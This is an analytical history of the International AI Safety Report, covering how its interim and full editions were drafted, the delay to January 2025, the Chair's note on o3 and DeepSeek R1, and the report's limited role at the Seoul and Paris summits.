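The interim report has over 130 pages, but the references begin on page 91. The executive summary takes six pages and opens with five highlights that fill little more than one. A minister could read the highlights on the way to the meeting, an official could read the summary and look up a section or two, and a determined specialist could read the whole text in a weekend.

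Before the summit, the British technology trade association techUK published an "initial reading" of the interim report, *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*. It is a sensible guide to the chapters, with page numbers, and most of its account of the findings follows the executive summary. But techUK also thought that the discussion of scaling, the practice of training models with ever more data and computing power, underlined "the importance of continued investment in computational infrastructure". The report had said only that companies were betting on this approach and that experts disagreed about how far it would go. techUK had little time to read the report and may have read its own priorities into it.

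Governments with a panel member had an advantage because the panel had already read drafts. The advantage was greatest where the member was an official, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce or Denise Wong of Singapore's media development authority, who could have briefed their ministers well before 17 May. Where the member was a professor, the people preparing for Seoul may have first seen the text that Friday, along with everyone else.

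Four days was too short for any delegation to ask its own scientists to check the findings, consult other ministries and then seek changes to a joint statement. It was long enough for a short presentation and a polite paragraph, and governments gave the report both. The third task in the programme, planning the final version, could be done largely without having read the interim one.

An earlier release would have helped, but because the summit date was fixed, it would have shortened an already short writing period.

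## Writing the full report between June and December 2024

The UK government's rules had set the second publication for the fourth quarter of 2024, but the full report came out on 29 January 2025.

The report was delayed by four weeks, a short time for a project of this size. The evidence suggests that the organisers moved it to suit a later French summit, though the writers may have run late instead.

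### How the deadline moved into 2025

When the UK government wrote the rules, "late 2024" and "before the French summit" meant roughly the same thing. In February 2024, *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*, from the British radio station LBC, still placed both the Korean and French summits in that year.

In its press release of 17 May 2024, the UK government said it expected the final version "by the end of 2024" and, further down, in time for the French summit, for which it gave no date.

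France probably fixed the date of the Paris summit within weeks of the Seoul summit. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* says France announced its ambition to host the next gathering in Paris right after Seoul. Governments had known since November 2023 that France would be the host, so the new information was probably the date. In a post after the Seoul summit, Bengio expected to present the final version of the report in France "next February". The consultancy Access Partnership gave the exact days, 10 and 11 February 2025, in its account of the Seoul summit. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* (2024), from the British research body the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), gave the same days and was online by late July.

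The February summit removed the reason to hurry and gave the organisers a reason to wait, because a long report released just before Christmas would no longer have been news when leaders met. It did not force the delay, since publishing in December would have kept both promises.

That they reasoned this way is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after Labour won the July 2024 election, sent the full report to a parliamentary committee on the day it came out. In his letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that it was appearing before the summit on 10 and 11 February, but did not explain why it had missed 2024. The UK government's press release that day, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* (2025), mentions the summit in its title but gives no reason for the delay either.

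The writers stopped on 5 December 2024, within the quarter that the rules had set, and the report came out 55 days later. The organisers had probably settled on January some time before the cutoff, because a team still hoping to publish in 2024 is unlikely to have kept writing until less than three weeks before Christmas. The team had probably edited the interim report almost until publication. For the full report, Bengio used part of the gap to add a note on o3, a model that OpenAI announced after the writing had ended.

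The writers had 202 days between the interim report's publication in May 2024 and the cutoff, only five more than the 197 days available for the interim report. But the UK had used almost half of that earlier period to choose the panel and draw up the rules. With that work done and a published text to build on, the team could use far more of its time for research and writing.

### A writing group almost twice as large

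Bengio and colleagues list 96 contributors to the full report, a total that includes Bengio himself, as the interim report's 75 did not.

| Group | Interim report | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Writing group, with its lead writer | 16 | 29 |
| Scientific lead | 1 | 1 |
| Chair | Not counted | 1 |
| **Total** | **75** | **96** |

The writing group grew the most. All 16 writers of the interim report stayed, and 13 joined them, including Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University, known for estimating the energy used to train language models, and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who often works with Arvind Narayanan. The main text grew faster than the group, from 69 pages to 191, or from a little over four pages per writer to between six and seven. Page counts are a rough measure of workload, since figures and layout also take up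 space.

The new senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and has warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who doubts the larger claims about AI's effect on economic growth. Both won Nobel prizes in October 2024, while the writers were still working on the report.

The panel's extra seat went to the OECD, which sent Jerry Sheehan, the head of its science and technology directorate. The rules called for a review of the panel after each summit, so the weeks after Seoul were the natural time to add a member. Adding the OECD may have helped the report reach more governments, because the OECD advises dozens of them and, according to a later UK government list of members, panel members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries.

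The UK also changed its nominee, replacing Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, with Chris Johnson, the science department's chief scientific adviser. That department paid for the report's staff, so Johnson was closer to the project's sponsor than McLean was.

### Comments from companies and civil society

Bengio had invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence in the May 2024 Chair's note, and the UK government repeated the invitation in its press release, without setting questions or a closing date. The full report lists 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies as reviewers. For the interim report, the secretariat had thanked five organisations, all British.

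Four of those five returned, and the new reviewers came from much further away, including the Israel Democracy Institute, the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Policies Association and AI Forum New Zealand. The Australian government lists four Australian reviewers among the 33: its temporary AI expert group, the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New and Harmony Intelligence. This suggests that some panel members recruited reviewers from their own countries. Australia's nominee, Bronwyn Fox, wanted more attention paid to First Nations peoples, which fits the inclusion of Old Ways New, an Indigenous-led consultancy.

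The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI and Mistral, the best-known French developer, are not on the list, which doesn't show whether they declined an invitation or never received one.

This was a large change, since Bengio had kept company representatives out of the interim report. According to the UK government's page for the full report, there was "no industry or government influence over the content", yet the chair and writers considered all the feedback and included it where needed. If a company's comment led the writers to change a sentence, the company influenced the content. The report's own claim that the writers had full discretion over the text is easier to defend, because they could ignore any comment.

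Readers cannot judge how much the comments mattered, because the acknowledgements give only names. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. Paragraph 7 of the AI report's rules requires openness about contributors' interests, and publishing the comments would have met that aim better than listing names.

### A structure for policymakers

In his foreword to the full report, Bengio wrote that since May it had become more rigorous in every section, added new topics, and adopted a structure more relevant to policymakers. The contents lists of the two reports show how the structure changed.

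The interim report had separate chapters on capabilities, methods for assessing AI systems, risks, and ways to mitigate those risks. The full report has three chapters, on capabilities, risks, and ways to manage them. It has no separate chapter on assessment, but the third chapter includes a section on identifying and assessing risks.

The change of emphasis is clearest in the treatment of "cross-cutting risk factors", the technical and societal conditions that made several risks worse at once. The interim report placed them at the end of its risk chapter. The full report instead has a section called "General challenges for risk management and policymaking", also divided into technical and societal parts. The writers seem to have reworked similar material for the people who have to act on it. They also marked gaps in the evidence, so officials can see where a confident claim would be premature.

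Bengio had wanted the next report to summarise the evidence more concisely, but the executive summary grew from six pages to ten. The writers put two pages of key findings before it, so ministers with little time had about as much to read as in May.

### Which gaps closed with more time

The second round is a rough test of how much the first deadline had limited the work. The deadline probably helped cause the gaps that closed once the writers had more time, but not the ones that stayed open.

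| Subject | Interim report | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | About 1 page | About 11 pages |
| Global AI divide | About 1 page | About 4 pages |
| Open-weight models | Mentioned, no detailed discussion | About 8 pages |
| Loss of control | About 3 pages | About 10 pages |
| Labour markets | About 3 pages | About 9 pages |
| Narrow AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Benefits | No systematic assessment | No systematic assessment |
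| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The test doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the writing group had also almost doubled and outside reviewers had commented. Growth in pages also means little unless it is compared with the growth of the whole risk chapter, which expanded roughly three and a half times, from about 27 pages to 96.

#### The environment and the divide

The environment section grew about elevenfold, far more than the chapter around it, and ended up slightly longer than the section on loss of control. Bengio had promised a fuller treatment of both subjects. The short early coverage of the environment is the clearest case of a gap that the deadline caused, because the writers expanded it as soon as they had time.

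The section on the divide grew about fourfold, just above the average. Its heading changed from "Global AI divide" to "Global AI R&D divide", which is more precise but directs attention to who builds AI. A reader from a poorer country may care at least as much about who can afford to use it. Lack of time explains why the first version was so thin, but not why the second was still among the shortest sections in the chapter.

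The growth of both sections also closely matched France's plans for the summit, but the order of events suggests that this was mostly a coincidence. *France stakes its place as an AI hub* (Axios, 2024) reported that in November 2024 Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, named equitable access to the technology and environmental sustainability among her goals for the summit. She thought that a gathering of leaders that discussed only safety would be "missing the point". Bengio had made his promise in May, and Axios published Chappaz's remarks on 22 November. The writing cutoff was 13 days later, and the writers could not have produced eleven pages on the environment in that time.

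#### Open-weight models

The full report has a separate section on open-weight models, "Impact of open-weight general-purpose AI models on AI risks", and Bengio cites them in his foreword as an example of the added topics.

The writers put the section at the end of the risk chapter rather than among the ways of managing risk. There, they could discuss how releasing a model's parameters raises or lowers the risks described earlier in the chapter, without proposing what governments should do. The rules therefore allowed a neutral account, and the writers had probably not had enough time to agree on one in the spring.

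The new reviewers may also have helped. Meta releases open-weight models, Hugging Face hosts them and the Mozilla Foundation campaigns for openness, so the writers could have heard the case for open release from its supporters. If so, time still mattered, because collecting and answering outside comments takes months.

#### Narrow AI

The full report was still restricted to general-purpose AI, although the writers no longer attributed this to the short writing time. The first deadline may still have affected the scope, because the writers had chosen the restriction partly for lack of time in the spring. Paragraph 12 required the second publication to build on the first, and the interim report's definitions and chapters all assumed general-purpose AI. Adding hiring software, facial recognition and recommendation algorithms in June 2024 would have meant rewriting most of the text.

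#### Policy and benefits

More time could not have led to policy recommendations, because the commission and the rules excluded them. The writers moved closer to policy with their section on the challenges that policymakers face. But the contents list has no section on what regulators have tried, although the rules would have allowed one and Ciarán Seoighe had asked for it. On this point the writers kept to their stricter reading of neutrality, even though they had months to reconsider it.

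The benefits of AI also stayed outside the report's aims. However, the full report's opening pages say that most applications of AI help people and organisations most of the time, a statement missing from the interim report's summary. This one sentence in a report of well over 200 pages doesn't change the focus on risk, but it briefly addresses Seoighe's complaint about the interim report's tone.

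### No second page of differing views

The full report's list of contents shows no equivalent of the interim report's "Differing views" page. The acronyms, glossary and references come directly after the conclusion.

The missing page does not prove that all 33 panel members agreed, because paragraph 33 of the rules also allows members to record their views in footnotes. The contributors again acknowledged, without naming anyone, that they disagreed on several questions. Neither the UK government's page about the panel nor its page for the full report mentions anyone who recorded a dissent.

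Seoighe was still Ireland's nominee, now for Research Ireland, which replaced Science Foundation Ireland. He could have repeated part of his objection, because the contents list has no section on education or human rights assessments, two of his requests. He may have held back because other sections covered them well enough, or because he thought one formal objection had made his point. The extra months also gave the chair and the secretariat more time to settle disagreements before publication.

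### Corrections after publication

On 18 February 2025, the UK government added translations of the executive summary into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish to its page for the full report. The page's change log lists no corrections.

That is weak evidence that nobody made any corrections. The log on the UK government's page for the interim report also lists none, only a link that officials added in October 2025. Yet copies of the interim report differ in small ways, so someone probably changed the file without logging it. The government later withdrew the page for the full report and directed readers to the project's own website for updates, so any later correction would belong there.

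The French translation of the summary appeared on the government's page only on 18 February, a week after the Paris summit ended.

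## AI advances after the text closed on 5 December 2024

The International AI Safety Report considered only evidence published before 5 December 2024. In the 55 days between then and publication, OpenAI announced o3, which had much higher test scores than any model in the text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model that was far cheaper to run. Bengio covered both in the two-page January 2025 Chair's note near the front, but the chapter on capabilities still treated OpenAI's previous model, o1, as the state of the art.

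### o3 and its test results

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, 15 days after the cutoff and 40 days before publication. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) reported that the company had not explained how the model worked or when customers might get it. People outside OpenAI therefore had almost no evidence about the model except its test scores.

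Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long series of intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, early enough for the International AI Safety Report to discuss it at length.

Bengio's note includes a chart of leading models' scores on four difficult tests between June 2023 and December 2024. The scores below come mostly from OpenAI's announcement, as Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* reported it.

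| Test | What it measures | Earlier score | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 2% (best existing models) | 25.2% |
| ARC-AGI | Abstract reasoning: finding the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples | About 25% to 32% (o1) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics, in a competition for elite American students | 83.3% (o1) | 96.7% |
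| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering, on real tasks from existing projects | 48.9% (o1) | 71.7% |

The o1 figure for SWE-bench Verified is o3's score minus the 22.8-point lead OpenAI claimed. For ARC-AGI, the technology site Digitpatrox gives o1 a score of 32%. But The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* reported that o3, even at its lowest setting, tripled o1's score, which implies that o1 scored about 25%. Both figures may be right, since a model's score depends on how much computing power the testers allow it.

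By September 2026 the four tests were of little use for measuring further progress. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model scored 97.5% on the same version of ARC-AGI. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that AI had solved every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rated that test flawed. o3 itself had missed only one question on AIME 2024.

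In December 2024 the ARC-AGI result was the most surprising of the four. It was also the best supported, because ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, carried out the testing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) noted that the best scores from OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to rise from 0% to 5%, and called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to unfamiliar tasks.

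ARC Prize also cautioned that OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and said it had not tested a version without that training. The model still failed some puzzles that people find very easy, and ARC Prize expected it to score below 30% on a harder version of the test.

### Inference scaling

Inference scaling means using more computing power at inference, the stage when a trained model produces answers. For example, the model can write a longer chain of thought, or produce many answers from which one is chosen. Developers had previously made most of their progress by training larger models on more data. Inference scaling adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a training run is paid for once.

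On the ARC-AGI test, o3 scored 75.7% when it made six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% when it made 1,024. Six attempts took 1.3 minutes and cost about $26 a puzzle, at prices that ARC Prize later updated, while 1,024 attempts took 13.8 minutes and cost about $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. Using 172 times as much computing power raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points for each doubling.

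That is only two settings on one test, but the pattern fits earlier evidence. The International AI Safety Report cites two studies from 2024 in which capabilities grew roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used at inference. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount, so each further gain of the same size takes more computing power than the last. The report describes a similar relationship between capabilities and the computing power used in training.

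Inference scaling mattered for the full report because experts disagreed about how much longer larger training runs would keep improving models. If those gains stopped, developers now had another way to improve their models. Inference scaling also made risks harder to judge from a test, since a model that fails a dangerous task with little computing power might succeed with more.

The high price of inference scaling was a reason to think it would matter less outside laboratories, but R1 weakened that reason. In his note, Bengio cited R1 as evidence that researchers were lowering the cost. TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*, citing the journal *Nature*, put the cost of running R1 at under $10, compared with over $370 for o1. This single comparison may not hold for other uses.

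Bengio's one sentence on R1 is about cost. He did not mention that R1 was an open-weight model, which made it at least as relevant to the report's new section on such models as to its passages on cost.

### The Chair's note

Bengio began the January 2025 Chair's note with o3's results. He wrote that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of the tests, and that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought the ARC-AGI result was out of reach. But he had no information about how o3 performed in the real world, particularly on open-ended tasks.

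He concluded that AI might continue to advance rapidly or even accelerate, that inference scaling might overcome some earlier limitations, and that researchers needed to understand better how developers' own use of AI could speed up development.

He was more guarded about risk. Earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of risks such as cyber and biological attacks, and he thought the o3 results were also relevant to jobs, loss of control and energy use. He added that people could use o3's capabilities to protect against malfunctions and misuse. He asked readers of the risk assessments to remember that AI "has gained capabilities since the report was written". There was no evidence yet of o3's effects in the real world, and none to confirm or rule out major new or immediate risks.

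Bengio listed the risks that o3 might affect but did not estimate how much any of them had changed, so readers had to judge that for themselves. He had little basis for an estimate, because OpenAI had published little about o3 beyond its scores. He called on researchers to produce evidence on safety and security "in the coming weeks and months".

The team also put daggers beside three of the key findings and two passages of the executive summary, and on the summary boxes that open the sections on current and future capabilities. The daggers' footnotes direct readers to the note. All of these passages concern what AI can do, how fast it is improving, or how policymakers should act before the evidence is complete.

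#### Adding a note instead of reopening the text

Bengio could have asked the writers to revise the chapter on capabilities. That would probably have meant sending new passages to the 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel over Christmas and in early January, after they had commented on the rest. It could also have restarted arguments, because o3 was directly relevant to questions that divided the contributors, such as how far scaling would go.

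The chair avoided much of this by writing the note in his own name. He could write "including myself" without asking 95 other people to agree. He could also keep revising the note until late, and its reference to R1 shows that he was still working on it in January. *2025 AI Safety Report*, Knott's slides for a university seminar in New Zealand, introduced the note under the heading "Stop press: o3".

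Another drawback of the chair writing the note alone was that it did not have to go through the months of drafting and outside review behind the other chapters, even though it was the first substantial text after the forewords and a page about the report. The note also plainly represents the chair's own views, despite the report's disclaimer.

### What o3 overtook in the text

The report's figures on reasoning and programming went out of date fastest. The International AI Safety Report stated that o1 could resolve 41% of a sample of real software tasks, and that the best system on a high-quality subset of SWE-bench had reached 45% in August 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 scored 71.7%. For GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that are hard for anyone without a PhD in the subject, the report's chart ended with o1-preview at 70% in September 2024. OpenAI claimed 87.7% for o3. However, OpenAI's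 chart, as described in the programmer Simon Willison's live notes on the announcement, showed o1-preview at 78.3%, so part of the apparent jump comes from different ways of testing.

These figures were out of date in one sense, but they still gave a fairly accurate picture of what people could use on 29 January 2025. The International AI Safety Report had limited its section on current capabilities to publicly available models, and o3 was not available that day.

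The International AI Safety Report's explanation of progress held up less well. Its summary box on future capabilities attributed recent improvements primarily to more computing power and data for training and to better algorithms, and described inference scaling as a potentially more effective additional approach. After o3, that ranking looked wrong. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues published the first Key Update, a short supplement that credited the year's advances mainly to new training techniques for step-by-step reasoning and enhancements at inference, rather than to larger models.

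The passage on abstract reasoning is harder to judge. The International AI Safety Report cited some scientists' view that general-purpose AI lacked the abstract reasoning of humans, and that overcoming this might take new ideas as well as more scale. The o3 result was evidence against the first claim. But ARC Prize argued that putting more computing power into GPT-4 could not have produced this result, and that further progress would depend on new ideas, which supports the second. The report had already listed ARC-AGI among the tests on which AI did well without memorising the answers, so a reader coming from Bengio's account of a breakthrough could easily be confused.

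### What held

The International AI Safety Report concluded that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and found support for each possibility. This central finding on pace still held after the o3 results, though such a wide range is hard to refute. The results made slow progress less likely, as Bengio's remark about acceleration implies, but one set of scores could not rule it out.

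The o3 model also did not affect the list of things that most experts said AI could not yet do. The list included household work by robots, consistently avoiding false statements, and completing projects that take several days. None of the four tests measures any of these.

The report's warnings about tests held up best. It had cautioned that high scores may not carry over to real use and that results depend heavily on how testers run a model. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that it was a different model from the one in the December test. The public model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, and it returned too few answers at high for a reliable score. On the harder version of ARC-AGI, it scored below 3% at both low and medium. OpenAI had adapted the public model for chat and other products,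 given it less computing power, and not trained it directly on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

FrontierMath scores are similarly uncertain. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives the best score in early 2025 as about 10%, less than half of what OpenAI had announced for o3. That figure may cover only models that outsiders could test.

### Whether the summit date was to blame

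The organisers could not delay the full report for long without missing the Paris summit, so on one reading the deadline forced them to publish a text that everyone involved knew was out of date. The 40 days between the o3 announcement and publication were enough for a two-page note, but probably not for another round of drafting and comments. Without the summit, the writers could have spent another month or two updating the figures and reconsidering each risk.

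The International AI Safety Report would have had little evidence for reassessing the risks in light of o3. When the full report came out, the public version of o3 was still more than two months away, and OpenAI had not explained how the model worked. Rebuilding the chapter around the December scores would have meant describing a model that customers never received. Waiting to test the public version would have delayed the report until at least late April, and other companies would have kept releasing models in the meantime.

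The later summit also gave Bengio time to add a note on o3 and to mention R1 in the month when DeepSeek became front-page news. On the original schedule, the report would have come out in mid-December, days before OpenAI announced o3, and would have had no note.

Some outside readers treated the late developments as support for the report's account of rapid progress. The law firm Wiggin thought that o3 and DeepSeek had more or less proved it right, and Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian firm, cited o3 as an example of how AI capabilities keep changing. Both described o3 as released, although OpenAI had only announced it, which suggests that some readers missed the note's caution about "early test results".

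When they later introduced the first Key Update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that the field was moving too fast for any single annual report. Introducing the update gave them a reason to stress the problem, but the dates support their claim, because almost any cutoff in late 2024 or early 2025 would have fallen just before an important model.

The second reading is therefore stronger, at least on the timing. The note was prominent and clear enough to stop a careful reader from taking the text as current, but it gave little updated information about risk. An official reading it would have learned only that o3 might have changed the danger of cyber attacks. More time before the summit would not have improved the update much.

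## The launch before the Paris summit in January 2025

The UK government published the full report on Wednesday, 29 January 2025, twelve days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. Delegations had eight more days to read than before the Seoul summit, but the main text was almost three times as long.

### The announcement

In its press release, the UK government predicted that the report would become "the global handbook on AI safety" and credited the work to 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries", the UN, the EU and the OECD. This overstates the governments' role, since they and the three organisations had nominated 33 of the 96 contributors and Bengio had appointed the writers. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), published the same day by Mila, Bengio's institute in Montréal, gives the correct total but makes the same mistake about who nominated the contributors.

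The British announcement named no particular risk, which is strange for the launch of a report on risks. In May 2024 officials had named terrorism, mass unemployment and loss of control. This time they wrote about "emerging risks" in general and about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own. Mila's staff were more specific. They listed cyberattacks, biological weapons, bias, loss of control and disruption of work, among other dangers, and mentioned that the most advanced systems matched PhD-level experts on tests in biology, chemistry and physics.

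Politics may explain some of the vagueness. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had published a plan for AI and economic growth with the prime minister earlier that month. His statement in the press release was mostly about growth and public services, though he said safety must be "baked in from the outset". Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust and fostering adoption", and neither minister mentioned any of the report's findings.

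### One foreword and a shorter title

The British and South Korean ministers had written separate forewords to the interim report, but Chappaz and Kyle signed a joint one for the January 2025 report, placed after the chair's foreword. They called the report a "global reference point" for leaders and acknowledged that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading. They also argued, "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety: safety brings trust!"

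This makes safety a means to adoption, which suited a British government looking for growth and a French host who wanted a summit about more than risk. It is also a shakier claim than the one in the International AI Safety Report, which says that people will enjoy AI's benefits *safely* only if someone manages the risks. That leaves open the possibility that AI spreads anyway, and by January 2025 it was spreading quickly, whether or not people had good reason to trust it.

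Still, the foreword was useful, because a minister of the host country said in it that the report "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the summit.

Officials probably already used the full report's shorter title, *International AI Safety Report*, because the leaders in Seoul had called it that eight months earlier. Meanwhile the hosts had dropped "safety" from the name of the summits, changing it from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit. The report's new title was slow to catch on. The Associated Press used the old one on the day of the launch, 29 January, and the Australian government uses it in the introduction to its page on the report, published the same day.

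### Coverage in the week of DeepSeek

The launch came in the week when DeepSeek's cheap chatbot was front-page news around the world. The Associated Press connected the two in its story, which Idaho Business Review published as *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks*. The story described the report as a rare case of cooperation between the United States and China while they were competing for the lead in AI.

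The connection gave a story about a literature review a political angle. But it depended on the claim that 30 countries, including those two, "backed" the report, when they had only nominated advisers. The agency also noted that Donald Trump had rescinded Joe Biden's AI safety policies on his first day in office, nine days before the launch. It reported that the authors meant the report to survive such changes of government, because each country could decide for itself how to respond.

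The story opens with job losses, terrorism and AI "running amok". It is more careful further down, reporting for example that AI models could provide step-by-step plans for biological or chemical weapons, but that it was unclear how well those plans dealt with the practical difficulties. The agency also interviewed Bengio and described the contributors' disagreements in several sentences. Euronews ran a version of the story as *AI could pose new risks such as job losses* (2025), with biological attacks also in the headline. In the trade press, Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* put more emphasis on how uncertain many of the threats were.

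A second round of coverage came in the week of the summit. Kenya's The Standard published a story by the news agency AFP, *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), about a presentation that Bengio gave in Paris on 6 February. The story is mostly about Bengio's own fears and his call for regulation, with little on the 96 contributors' findings.

All four of these stories mention the Paris summit, two of them in the first lines, so the date helped the report get into the news.

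### A summit about investment

France had planned a much bigger event than the one in Seoul. According to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*, it began with two days of science at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris on 6 and 7 February, followed by a weekend of cultural events. A forum for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners opened at the Grand Palais on 10 February, and heads of state and government met there the next day.

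President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to attract money and to present France as Europe's leader in AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that in his speech on 10 February he described a European model of AI built on intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children. He left out safety and fundamental rights, which had long been central to the EU's approach. He had also told French regional newspapers that "we should not be afraid of innovation", according to Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears* (2025).

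Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet gave the harshest account of the programme in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for a British defence and security think tank. They counted $112 billion in French investment commitments, alongside further billions from European companies and the European Commission. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". In their view the hosts had "sidelined the 100 scientists" behind the report. Campos founded SaferAI, one of the organisations that reviewed the full report, so he had a stake in its reception. (The commentary also dates the scientists' commission to Seoul, when it came from Bletchley Park.)

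Even people who wanted the report to matter expected it to be a small part of the summit. *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*, a guide Bello (2025) wrote for the Future of Life Institute, listed four things to expect from Paris. The report came last, after a foundation to give developing countries open-source AI tools, a set of 35 projects to show what current AI could do, and an agreement on the environment.

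### Where Bengio presented it

The UK government says on its page for the full report that the report was presented at the AI Action Summit, but it doesn't name a session. The presentations that organisers, participants and journalists described all seem to have taken place outside the Grand Palais.

| Date | Event | Audience | Role of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Presentation at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university | Scientists and journalists | Main subject |
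| 10 February | Panel at a forum of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation | Invited guests | Part of a wider discussion |
| 11 February | Roundtable held by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique with Microsoft and Impact AI | Invited guests | Ten-minute talk |

The forum on 10 February was probably the report's closest contact with ministers in Paris. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York and a senior adviser to the report, attended and wrote in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* (2025) that he had never been among so many current and former ministers. The speakers included Kyle and Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister.

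Bengio shared the panel with Alondra Nelson, another senior adviser, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Accounts of what Fu said about the report differ a good deal. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* opens with her making fun of it. She thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" document and said she hadn't finished the Chinese translation, which ran to about 400 pages. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an article based on what she said in Paris, doesn't include the joke. In it she says the report "received much attention in China" and singles out its closing point that societies and governments will decide how AI turns out.

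She may well have said both. The joke is somewhat fair, since few officials are likely to have read 191 pages in twelve days. It also shows that someone had translated the whole text into Chinese by then, more than a week before the UK government published its Chinese version of the summary. The BBC places the panel before the summit, but Tsinghua and the South China Morning Post date it to the Monday the summit opened.

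The third event was on the last afternoon. Renaissance Numérique's programme, *AI Evaluation & Learning from High-Stakes Industries & Technologies*, lists Bengio from 5.45 to 5.55. He spoke after a former French prime minister and before an hour-long panel with Microsoft, the OECD, Singapore's AI safety institute and the non-profit Partnership on AI.

*Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (Van de Blankevoort, 2025), a summary of the discussion that followed, calls the report "now famous". Yet all the panellists agreed that the most pressing problem was the lack of a global scientific consensus on AI risks and on how to evaluate and reduce them. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI wanted international scientific institutions with clear ways of reaching consensus. The panellists had just heard from the chair of the report, which governments had supported partly to build that consensus.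 Their complaint was fair, though, because the report mostly records where scientists disagree, and a literature review can't settle how companies should test their models. Denise Wong, who had been Singapore's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, was more generous and called the report a first step.

McDermid also describes a presentation by Bengio that led to a discussion of concentrated power, cyber security and how little AI systems understand about themselves. Participants generally agreed that reducing risk needed policy as well as engineering. McDermid doesn't say where this was, but he separately describes the "summit proper" in the Grand Palais, where he sat on a panel about trust, governance and industry commitments. So safety had a place in the main programme, and Campos and Touzet went a little too far when they claimed that the organisers had excluded any follow-up to the promises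 companies made in Seoul.

Even so, the report had a less prominent place in Paris than in Seoul. In Seoul, a member of the secretariat had presented the interim version in a session where ministers were supposed to use it. In Paris, the chair presented the finished report himself, mostly to people who already knew the subject. The OECD had a seat on the panel, but its list of 14 events connected with the summit includes none about the report.

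### The Paris statement

The leaders' text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, does not mention the International AI Safety Report. The report came out of the Bletchley summit, and ministers at the Seoul summit had said they looked forward to reading it. In the statement's one paragraph on safety, the signatories wrote, "We commend the role of the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and Seoul Summits", and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity".

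The statement's signatories named science as the first of their three principles and repeated their commitment to an "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI", which the UN was planning.

#### Why the report is missing

Judging by the dates, Bengio's presentations could not have changed the summit statement. *Leaked*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, described a draft dated 30 January, the day after the launch, that barely mentioned the risks of AI. EU countries considered the statement in writing from 5 February and, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), finished at 19:09 on 6 February with every delegation in favour. Bengio spoke at the École normale supérieure that day, which was also the first of the two science days. Bello understood the science days to be for informing diplomats before the summit. The Council of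 the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which its staff sent to delegations on 7 February, changed only a detail of the title.

However, timing can't be the whole explanation. Seoul's ministers had the interim report for only four days and still noted its publication, which takes one sentence. The French government had a nominee on the panel who could comment on drafts, and Chappaz had signed the foreword, so whoever drafted the Paris statement must have known the report was coming.

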